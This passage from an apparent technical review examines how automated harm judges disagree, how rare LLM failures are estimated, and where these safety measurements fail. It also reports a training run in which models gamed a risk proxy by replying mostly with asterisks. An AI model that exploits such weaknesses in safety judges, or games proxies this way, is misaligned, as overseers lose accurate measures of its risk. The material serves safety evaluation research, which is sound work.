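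The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of the variation came from paraphrasing the judge's prompt. Even paraphrases that most evaluators would treat as interchangeable gave DeepSeek V3 different rates. The rate was 21.1% with a paraphrase that opened with "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% with one that opened with "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level".

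Rankings of the six models held up better than the rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all twelve prompts, and the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between prompts was 0.89. The changes were mostly in the middle of the ranking. Zhang reports that the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unstable in 83.6% of recalculations on randomly redrawn requests. This sounds worse than it is, because a recalculation counts as unstable even if most of the prompts agree on the order. On the original requests, GLM-5 had the higher rate under nine prompts and the lower rate under two, with one tie. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also judging its own answers here, and its rate ranged from 4.8% to 21.9%.)

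Copyright requests account for most of the variation in the overall rate. Their rate varied by 39.6 percentage points between prompts. They are a quarter of all requests, so they alone could move the overall rate by 9.9 points. The overall rate, averaged across the six models, moved by about 11.9 points. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by only 4.3 points, but that is still a lot when the average rate is 5.5%, so the problem also matters to an evaluator interested in catastrophes. The rate for harassment didn't vary because the judge flagged none of those answers.

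Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording was right. The highest rate may be the most accurate one.

### Different judges on the same outputs

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared two popular judges, StrongREJECT and HarmBench's own classifier, on 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten attack methods, excluding copyright requests. StrongREJECT consistently counted fewer attacks as successful, as expected from its narrower definition of success. The size of the gap varied, so the choice of judge can affect comparisons between models. The gap reached 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, and it differed widely even among four models built from the same base model.

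Larger panels also disagree. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges on about 563,000 answers. The judges' chance-corrected agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.232. On a separate set of 42,899 answers, LlamaGuard 4 flagged 3.5%, while StrongREJECT and a judge built on Claude each flagged 25.1%.

A judge's instructions can evidently matter more than the model it runs on. In Jeon and colleagues' panel, StrongREJECT and the Claude judge both used Claude Haiku 4.5 with different instructions, and they barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.033. The SorryBench and AILuminate judges had a kappa of 0.668, even though they ran on models from different companies.

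In *ASCII Attack* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), at least one of five judges disagreed with the majority on 62.9% of one set of answers. When five yes-or-no verdicts split, one or two judges are in the minority, so the average judge dissented less often, on between 12.6% and 25.2% of the answers. All five agreed that this set was more harmful than a comparison set but disagreed about how much more.

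### Finding out why judges disagree

An evaluator can test for three causes of disagreement in turn: random inconsistency, different cut-offs and different ideas of harm. The counts below are invented, and each case has 1,000 outputs.

Start by running one judge twice on the same outputs. Nothing else has changed, so any disagreement between the runs is random inconsistency.

| | Second run flags | Second run passes |
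|---|---|---|
| First run flags | 70 | 30 |
| First run passes | 30 | 870 |

Two runs of the same judge each flag 100 cases, a failure rate of 10%, but they share only 70 of those flags. If another judge also shares about 70 flags with the first, the two judges may disagree no more than the first judge's own two runs do.

Many evaluators set a judge's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero. Reruns then agree almost perfectly, but trivial details can still change the verdict on a borderline output, so it is better to test with several paraphrases of the prompt. Zhang used a temperature of zero and reports no reruns, but random inconsistency is a poor explanation of those results because the third paraphrase gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate in all four combinations.

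Next, compare two judges and look at the cases that only one of them flags. If they differ in their cut-offs, one judge's flags will contain the other's:

| | Judge B flags | Judge B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 100 | 0 |
| Judge A passes | 150 | 750 |

In real data the zero would be a small number, because of random inconsistency. If the judges give scores, the evaluator can raise judge B's cut-off until B also flags 100 outputs. If these are nearly the same 100, the judges agree on the order of the outputs and disagree only about where harm begins. People then have to choose the cut-off, even if the evaluator averages 10% and 25%.

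A difference in cut-offs can affect some models' rates more than others', since a lower cut-off adds the most flags to models with many borderline answers. The uneven gaps that Beyer and colleagues found are therefore compatible with judges that share an idea of harm. But lowering the cut-off can't reduce any model's rate. In Zhang's study, asking for one overall verdict instead of a claim-by-claim assessment raised the average rate across five models but cut MiniMax M2's from nearly 3% to 0.4%. The drop amounts to only about ten answers, but it suggests that changing the question format did more than move the cut-off.

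Finally, with the cut-offs set so that both judges flag the same number of outputs, count each judge's flags by type of harm. Suppose that half of the 1,000 outputs are medical advice and half are replies to angry customers:

| | Judge A flags | Judge B flags |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 80 | 25 |
| Replies to angry customers | 20 | 75 |

Both judges give a failure rate of 10%, but they can share at most 45 flags, so comparing only the totals would hide their disagreement. Judge A ranks the medical advice as the more dangerous category and judge B ranks it as the less dangerous one, so a chatbot that gives bad advice politely would look worse to A than to B. No cut-off will reconcile the two rankings, so the evaluator has to decide which harms count or report a separate rate for each.

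The order of the tests matters. If the proxies flag different numbers of cases, the difference in cut-offs alone can also reverse the ranking of two categories when one has many borderline cases and the other has a few severe ones.

### Several harms and three judges in one number

*SHARP* tests eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate each answer without knowing which model wrote it. *SHARP* converts their ratings to scores from 0 to 1 for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable information, then combines the scores and reports CVaR.

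For each type of harm, the three scores $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ combine into

$$h = t \log\left(\frac{e^{X_1/t}+e^{X_2/t}+e^{X_3/t}}{3}\right), \qquad t = 0.2$$

Scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 give 0.50, between their mean of 0.3 and their maximum of 0.7. The four results then add up to a "cumulative log-risk":

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log(1-h_i+10^{-6})$$

An answer with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.69 + 0.36 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.38. CVaR is the average of $L$ over the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 of them. These are the results for six of the models, with the last column showing CVaR for the same answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where $H = 1-\prod(1-h_i)$:

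| Model | Mean of $L$ | CVaR of $L$ | CVaR of $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

According to the paper's abstract, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk, but its results include no such pair. All eleven models rank in the same order by CVaR as by the mean, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. CVaR therefore adds little information beyond the mean for this set of prompts.

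The choice of scale matters more. Llama 3.1 405B's tail is five times as bad as Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the log scale but only 1.3 times as bad on the scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 also swap ranks, although they are too close to separate statistically. *SHARP* describes its scores as meaningful only in their order, so they don't support averaging. A type of harm with a score of 0.99 adds 4.6 to the log-risk, while one with a score of 1 adds 13.8. The 13.8 comes entirely from the $10^{-6}$ added to the formula to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

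The ranking doesn't depend much on any single judge. Removing GPT-5.1 leaves it unchanged, and removing either of the others reverses the order of three of the 55 pairs of models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both a judge and the safest model in the results, but removing it as a judge could lower its rank by three places at most. Removing one judge can't reveal a bias that all three share, though, and *SHARP* has no human ratings to check them against.

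The judges agreed less about individual prompts. Rank correlations between pairs of judges averaged 0.46 to 0.70, depending on the type of harm. Many of these differences cancel out over 901 prompts, but they matter for CVaR, which depends on finding the worst 45. Choosing prompts by a noisy score favours those whose harm the judges overrated, so the estimated tail will tend to be worse than the real one.

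### Judges that are harsh about different things

In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had a jury of five open models score 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven types of harm, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores show how harsh each model is overall, and the multiples compare its score for one type of harm with the jury's average for that type.

| Juror | Average score | Harsh on | Lenient on |
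|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.158 | Social harm (2.08×) | |
| Nemotron 30B | 0.117 | Privacy (2.33×), wrong information (1.39×) | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.110 | Psychological (1.52×), economic harm (1.49×) | Wrong information (0.40×) |
| OLMo 32B | 0.081 | | Privacy (0.13×), social harm (0.30×) |
| Ministral 14B | 0.072 | | Economic harm (0.40×), privacy (0.54×) |

Gemma is the harshest juror and Ministral the most lenient, yet their scores correlate better than any other pair's (0.53). They tend to rank answers similarly but differ in how severely they score them, which looks largely like a difference in cut-offs. Nemotron and Qwen have similar average scores but the weakest correlation (0.23). Nemotron is harsh on wrong information and Qwen is very lenient on it, which looks more like a difference in how they define harm. An evaluator who chose jurors by average harshness would have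 considered Nemotron and Qwen nearly interchangeable.

Ministral also wrote all the answers, so its leniency may be bias towards its own work. The study can't test this because it included no other model's answers.

For each type of harm, the system takes the median of the five jurors' scores, and it calls an answer critical if any of the seven medians reaches 0.4. By this rule, 13.4% of the answers to one set of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam were critical. But the jurors' instructions described scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as "Acceptable (minor concerns)", so a median between 0.4 and 0.5 made an answer critical even though the jurors had been told that such a score meant acceptable. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge the mismatch and recommend aligning the instructions with the threshold.

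### Combining the verdicts, or not

One answer in *No-Harm-Jury* shows how the usual rules differ. An exam question described a girl with fever, a rash and an enlarged liver and spleen after a summer in Indonesia, and Ministral answered that she probably had typhoid. The jurors scored this answer for two types of harm, including epistemic harm, which covers promoting pseudoscience and displacing clinical expertise.

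| Type of harm | Scores | Mean | Median | *SHARP*'s formula | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| Epistemic | 0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.4, every rule flags the answer for wrong information, but only the highest-score rule flags it for epistemic harm. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa point out that this is a textbook description of typhoid, so the answer was probably right. No rule for combining the scores can correct a mistake that four of the five jurors share.

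*Averaging* works well when a judge's scores vary randomly. Running the same judge five times and averaging its scores reduces the noise with little effort. Averaging works badly when judges have different cut-offs, because the result then depends on how many harsh judges are on the panel.

The median resists a single extreme score, but two unreliable jurors out of five can still corrupt the verdict, although Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa say they can't. If three reliable jurors give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, their median is 0.3. Add two unreliable jurors who both give 1, and the median rises to 0.5, which is above the threshold. Two unreliable jurors can move the median anywhere within the range of the other three, but not outside it. Like a majority vote, the median also hides a problem that only one juror notices. Nemotron was far more sensitive to privacy than the other jurors, and privacy led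 to only one critical verdict in the whole study. If Nemotron was right about privacy, the median discarded correct information.

Flagging an output if any judge flags it tends to raise the failure rate, as it does with human raters. On the test answers in Jeon and colleagues' study, this rule would give a failure rate of at least 25.1%, while requiring a unanimous vote would give at most 3.5%. An evaluator who fears missing a catastrophe can still use the rule to choose which outputs people should read, along with a random sample of the rest.

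Some researchers drop the disputed cases. To get cleaner training data, Jeon and colleagues kept only answers that none of their seven judges flagged or that at least five did. This removed 45% of the data and raised kappa from 0.232 to 0.805. The increase isn't evidence that the remaining labels are correct, because the filter selected for agreement. Dropping disputed cases would be a serious mistake when estimating a failure rate, as the disputed responses in DisaBench showed.

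*Reporting every judge separately* is usually the best default, because a single averaged rate per model can hide whether a decision depends on the judge. Suppose a company will release a model only if at most 10% of its answers to HarmBench are harmful. In Zhang's results, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 meet that limit under all twelve wordings, and DeepSeek V3 fails it under all twelve. The decision depends on the wording only for the other three models, so those three deserve human attention.

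Reporting a separate rate for each judge lets a company quote whichever is lowest. The evaluator should name the main judge and publish its exact prompt before seeing any results, then report the other judges' rates beside the main judge's rate. The range from the lowest rate to the highest covers only the judges somebody thought to try, so it isn't a confidence interval, and the true rate may lie outside it.

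*Human adjudication* can settle disagreements between judges. In the earlier example with different cut-offs, people would read the 150 outputs that only judge B flagged. If they found 45 of them harmful, the failure rate would be (100 + 45) / 1,000 = 14.5%, assuming the judges were right about the 850 outputs on which they agreed. Reading these 150 takes far less work than reading all 1,000, and the review can change a conclusion. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which an automated judge had put OpenAI's o1 about 9 percentage points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at resisting attacks. After human review, the lead was 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

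### Why agreement is weak evidence

If judges made unrelated mistakes, a unanimous verdict from a large panel would almost always be correct. In practice they often make the same ones. When $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391, so its nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. Recruiting more judges of the same sort would hardly help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

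Similar training text and a shared rubric probably explain only part of the judges' shared error. Judges with the same rubric will all miss whatever it leaves out. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges choosing between pairs of answers were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Some outputs may mislead almost any reader. Neither study tested ratings of harm, so the exact figures may not apply here.

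Judges on a panel can also disagree often and still share errors. Chance-corrected agreement among those ten judges was only 0.20. Low agreement is therefore not evidence that the judges are independent, and a unanimous verdict from a panel that often disagrees is weaker evidence than it seems.

Shared errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 1 output in 100,000 is harmful, and three judges each catch 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, all three will flag only 1 in a million harmless outputs, and about 88% of unanimous flags will be real failures. Now suppose each judge is just as accurate, but a tenth of each judge's false flags fall on the same outputs because those outputs contain something that all three mistake for harm. Then 1 harmless output in 1,000 gets a unanimous flag, and only about 1 unanimous flag in 140 is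 a real failure.

The evaluator can't see this from the verdicts alone, so people need to read a random sample of the outputs on which the judges agree, both flagged and passed, as well as the disputed ones. Evidence that doesn't come from reading the same text also helps. If an agent appears to have deleted a customer's files, the server's deletion records are better evidence than a fourth language model's opinion of the transcript.

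## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

If a failure happens once in ten million uses and an evaluator has tested a million, the test probably contains no failures. The evaluator can still estimate the rate in two ways. *Importance sampling* means sampling from a distribution in which failures are more common, then reweighting the results to recover the original rate. *Extrapolation* means measuring how close the system comes to failing on the test inputs, then extending the trend to rarer inputs. Importance sampling needs only a yes-or-no label for harm, while extrapolation needs a graded score.

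### Making failures common, then discounting them

To use importance sampling on a language model, the evaluator draws answers from a second, more failure-prone model. Both models assign a probability to every possible answer, so the evaluator can calculate how much likelier each answer was under the second model and count it for that much less. With $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ to one request, the estimated failure rate is

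$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the answer's probability under the original model, $q(x)$ is its probability under the sampling model, and $h(x)$ is 1 if the judge flags the answer and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is the answer's weight.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully 1 time in 10,000, and the sampling model does so half the time. If the sampling model makes every harmful answer more common by the same factor, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the sampling model will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, the true rate. Five hundred answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

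Angell and colleagues applied this method to the 313 harmful requests and five models from their test of repeated sampling, again counting an answer as harmful if StrongREJECT scored it at 0.75 or above. They made a less safe version of each model and tuned it on a tenth of the requests so that its harmful answers would resemble the original's. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 answers by the original model. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts on harmless questions, and it reduced the number of samples needed most for the rarest behaviours.

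The brute-force check is weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would expect one failure in 10,000 answers, but a single failure is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests that produced no failures in 10,000 answers. Some estimates were far lower than any rate the check could test, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

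### When the sampling model misses a kind of failure

An estimate that low may only mean that the sampling model failed in different ways from the original model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

Suppose the original model gives dangerous instructions openly in 0.005% of its answers and hides them in a short story in another 0.005%, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The sampling model gives them openly half the time but writes such a story only once in 100,000 answers. With 500 samples, there is a 99.5% chance that no story appears, in which case the estimate will be about 0.005%, half the true rate. If one does appear, its weight is 0.00005 / 0.00001 = 5, which raises the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. The average over many repetitions is correct, but almost every run gives an estimate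 that is too low. The evaluator would get no warning, because the weights in a run with no story are all similar and the margin of error looks small.

Yang and colleagues tested their own version of importance sampling on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, a small and old model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Each estimate took only 128 samples, although the sampling model had to be trained first. A program can check these events without error, since they were things like particular words appearing in the output, but nobody has a comparable set of verified answers for harm.

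Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, obtained less favourable results with Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method. They used a tiny story-writing model that continued one opening with a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the method's estimates averaged 1.7 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000. Plain sampling with the same number of samples would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000, so the method was less precise than counting failures.

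Liu and colleagues' own method, *weighted ensemble* sampling, draws every word from the original model. It pauses partway through a batch of answers, copies those that seem headed for failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the answers' weights to keep the estimate unbiased. The best version had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000 and was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. In three categories of StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, its estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. Liu and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and Angell and colleagues might have tuned theirs better, but the results are a good reason to check the efficiency gains on each new system before relying on them.

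### What importance sampling counts

Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 may come entirely from false flags.

The effect of false flags depends on which answers trigger them. If the judge mistakes useless, half-compliant answers for harmful ones, the less safe sampling model will probably produce many of them, and the estimate will include them consistently. Mistakes about plain refusals have a more erratic effect. In the example with 500 samples, harmless answers are half as common under the sampling model as under the original, so each has a weight of about 2. A single wrongly flagged refusal would add 2 / 500 = 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, 40 times the true failure rate.

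People can remove these errors by reading the flagged answers, which importance sampling makes much easier. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 250 failures would normally take about 2.5 million answers, but here it takes 500. The reviewers need to add up the weights of the answers they confirm, because counting the answers can be very misleading. Suppose the judge flags 250 answers and people confirm 249 of them, a precision of 99.6%. If the one false flag is a refusal with a weight of 2 and the others each have a weight of 0.0002, the confirmed answers have a total weight of only about 0.05, and about 98% of the estimate comes from the one mistake. For a few important requests, people could read all 500 answers and do without the judge.

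Changing the definition of harm afterwards is harder with importance sampling. With ordinary samples, an evaluator who has kept every score can move the severity threshold and count again. Liu and colleagues tuned each method to find stories that scored at least 5 on a toxicity classifier, then reused the samples with lower thresholds. These are the estimated rates per million stories for one opening, with the weighted ensemble represented by one of its four versions:

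| Threshold | Reference rate | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 44 | 45 | 42 |
| 4.5 | 66 | 53 | 68 |
| 4 | 122 | 78 | 121 |
| 3 | 289 | 121 | 285 |

At the lowest threshold, importance sampling missed 58% of the toxic stories. The sampling model had learned to write the most toxic stories, so it produced too few of the milder ones that also count as toxic at that threshold. An evaluator who expects disagreement about the threshold should tune the sampling model to the lowest one anyone is likely to propose, or use a method that samples from the original model.

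The choice of estimator depends on a judgment about how harmful overestimates and underestimates would be. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared ways of estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion on small models. Their own method usually did better when the two errors counted about equally, but a method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted for much more. For a catastrophe, overestimating the rate is usually less harmful than underestimating it, so an evaluator may reasonably prefer the less accurate method.

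Importance sampling normally requires access to the model's probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack. It also involves causing failures on purpose, which is acceptable for text that nobody will use but riskier for an agent with access to real systems.

### Extending a line from the riskiest prompts

Extrapolation avoids deliberately causing failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt can have a measurable chance of causing a failure even if it hasn't caused one yet. They call this chance $p$ the prompt's *elicitation probability*, and convert it to a score:

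$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$. The forecast then works as follows:

1. Score a sample of prompts, typically 100 to 1,000, from the population the model will face.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. With 1,000 prompts, the highest is about a 1-in-1,000 score and the tenth highest about a 1-in-100 score.
3. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
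4. Set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, $\psi(n) = -(\log n + b)/a$. Convert this back to a probability with $p = \exp(-\exp(-\psi))$.

(Jones and colleagues print a minus sign before $b$ in the last formula, but their own line gives a plus.)

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the line becomes straight far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern, but an evaluator with only ten points can't confirm that the line stays straight.

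### How the choice of judge changes the forecast

Two points are enough to show how the method responds to a different measure of harm. Suppose one judge's labels imply that 1 prompt in 100 reaches $p = 0.000001$ and 1 in 1,000 reaches $p = 0.0001$. A second judge's labels imply the same value for 1 prompt in 1,000, but $p = 0.00001$ for 1 in 100.

| Rarity of prompt | First judge | Second judge |
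|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 0.28% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% | 0.9% |

If $\psi$ follows a straight line, $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time prompts become ten times rarer. For the first judge, $-\log p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 2/3. Three more tenfold steps give 9.2 × (2/3)³ = 2.73, so $p = e^{-2.73}$, or 6.5%. For the second judge, $-\log p$ falls from 11.5 to 9.2, a factor of 0.8. Three more steps bring it to 4.72, so $p$ is 0.9%.

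The second judge rates the common prompts ten times as dangerous, but its forecast is seven times lower because higher scores on common prompts make the line flatter. A stricter judge can therefore produce a lower forecast. The two judges differ by only 0.0009 percentage points on the measured prompts, which most evaluators would ignore.

Jones and colleagues also had to choose a measure of harm. They studied requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. In most of the experiments, $p$ was the probability that the model would give one fixed, handwritten answer containing harmful instructions. This takes little compute, because a single pass through the model gives the probability of a known answer, without sampling thousands of answers. But it doesn't count the same instructions worded differently.

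Multiplying the forecast by a constant doesn't correct for the missing wordings. If all harmful answers together were ten times as likely as the fixed one, the first judge's measured values would become 0.001% and 0.1%. The forecast for 1 prompt in a million would then rise from 6.5% for the fixed answer to 22%, whereas multiplying by ten would give 65%.

Jones and colleagues used two other measures. The first was the probability of a revealing keyword, given the earlier words of the fixed answer. The second was the share of sampled answers that contained the keyword anywhere. This is closest to what an evaluator wants to know, but it takes far more computation to measure, and it would still count an answer as a failure if it named an ingredient only to warn about it.

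### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 prompts for each substance. They used small samples to forecast the highest probability in much larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the true values. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72% across all sample sizes and models.

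The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

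The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude on sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the keyword measure. Part of this improvement probably comes from the higher probabilities. A forecast of 10% can be at most ten times too low, while a forecast of one in a billion can be off by a much larger factor.

Jones and colleagues also combined the probabilities for all the prompts to forecast the chance of at least one failure in a given number of uses, since the highest probability for any one prompt isn't a failure rate. With 1,000 test prompts, this forecast was off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

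None of the tests used more than 500,000 prompts, and the test prompts came from the same source as the later ones, but real users change their behaviour and attackers adapt to the model. A prompt's risk also depends heavily on its wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the tested model's safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewrite.

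Angell and colleagues also used 30% of these 7,725 rewrites to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. However, they split the rewrites at random, so almost every prompt in the larger group had a close paraphrase in the smaller one. This made the test easier than predicting the risk of requests nobody has thought of.

Pernice and Aranguri combine the two routes in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They blend a model with a less safe version of itself in varying proportions, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. On requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100, the method was as good as plain sampling at predicting which ones the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts, and it used up to 30 times fewer samples. This test measures how well the method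 sorts requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate. The predictions were also checked against a judge's labels, and over 100,000 attempts even a very low false-positive rate can make it look as if the model answered a request that it always refused.

### Why forecasts go wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse the error in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. They write the forecast minus the true highest score as

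$$T + C - G + \text{a remainder}$$

$T$ is noise in the few scores that determine the line. The highest of 1,000 scores may really be a 1-in-3,000 score, but the method always treats it as 1 in 1,000. With ten points, this makes forecasts slightly too high on average. $C$ comes from curvature. If scores rise faster than the line as prompts become rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high.

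$G$, the most worrying error for anyone estimating catastrophes, arises when real use contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test missed. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous in this way, a test of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while 10,000 uses will contain about ten. The fitted line then describes only the common prompts, so the forecast may be far too low even though the line can look perfectly straight. A better formula won't help if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

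Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. They based each prompt's score on the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast, and larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

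Those factors are medians at the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, and each forecast used only 44 test prompts. A larger test can change the direction of the error. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-0.6B with a very similar score, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000.

The choice of score can also change whether the forecast is too high or too low. Schwarzer and Niekum used Qwen3-0.6B to measure how unlikely the chatbot's replies were in the same sample of conversations, once as an average per token (a word or part of a word) and once as a total for the whole reply. With 5,000 test prompts, the forecast was too high on average for the first score and too low for the second. Neither score measures harm, but an evaluator makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether to average a judge's score over an agent's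 steps or add it up.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test group and a large group that represents real use. They forecast the large group's highest risk scores from the small group and adjust the model to reduce the error. They block any change that would reduce the error by raising a risk score, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

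They tried this in a *gridworld*, a simple simulation in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually has none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 has about three. The risk score is the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible route. These are the factors by which each approach reduced the squared forecast error:

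| Approach | Alone | With a correction fitted to past forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1 | 6 |
| Training for the highest reward | 15 | 26 |
| Training for accurate forecasts | 14 | 52 |

Training for accurate forecasts was no better than ordinary training for reward until the correction was added. The correction halved the squared error and made the agent safer, reducing its worst loss to less than a third of the original. This is encouraging, but the gridworld has an exact cost function, so the experiment doesn't address how to choose a proxy.

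The language-model experiments do need a proxy. In one, a model had to keep a password secret, and the risk score was based on the probability that its reply would begin with the password. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so forecasts that had typically been off by a factor of more than 50 were now off by a factor of less than 2. A model could have achieved this by leaking the password later in its reply, so Schwarzer and Niekum also sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version never did.

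The first attempt on real toxic prompts shows that a proxy can be badly misleading. All twelve training runs improved the forecasts, and the highest probability of an offensive first word fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude, depending on the size of the model. But the models had stopped working. All of them began their replies with asterisks, and in a check of three models, most replies to ordinary questions contained only asterisks. A penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had acted at the wrong place in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum report this failure and don't count those runs as evidence. A gentler form of training later reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 while leaving 79 of 80 ordinary replies normal.

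### Does a mild failure predict a severe one?

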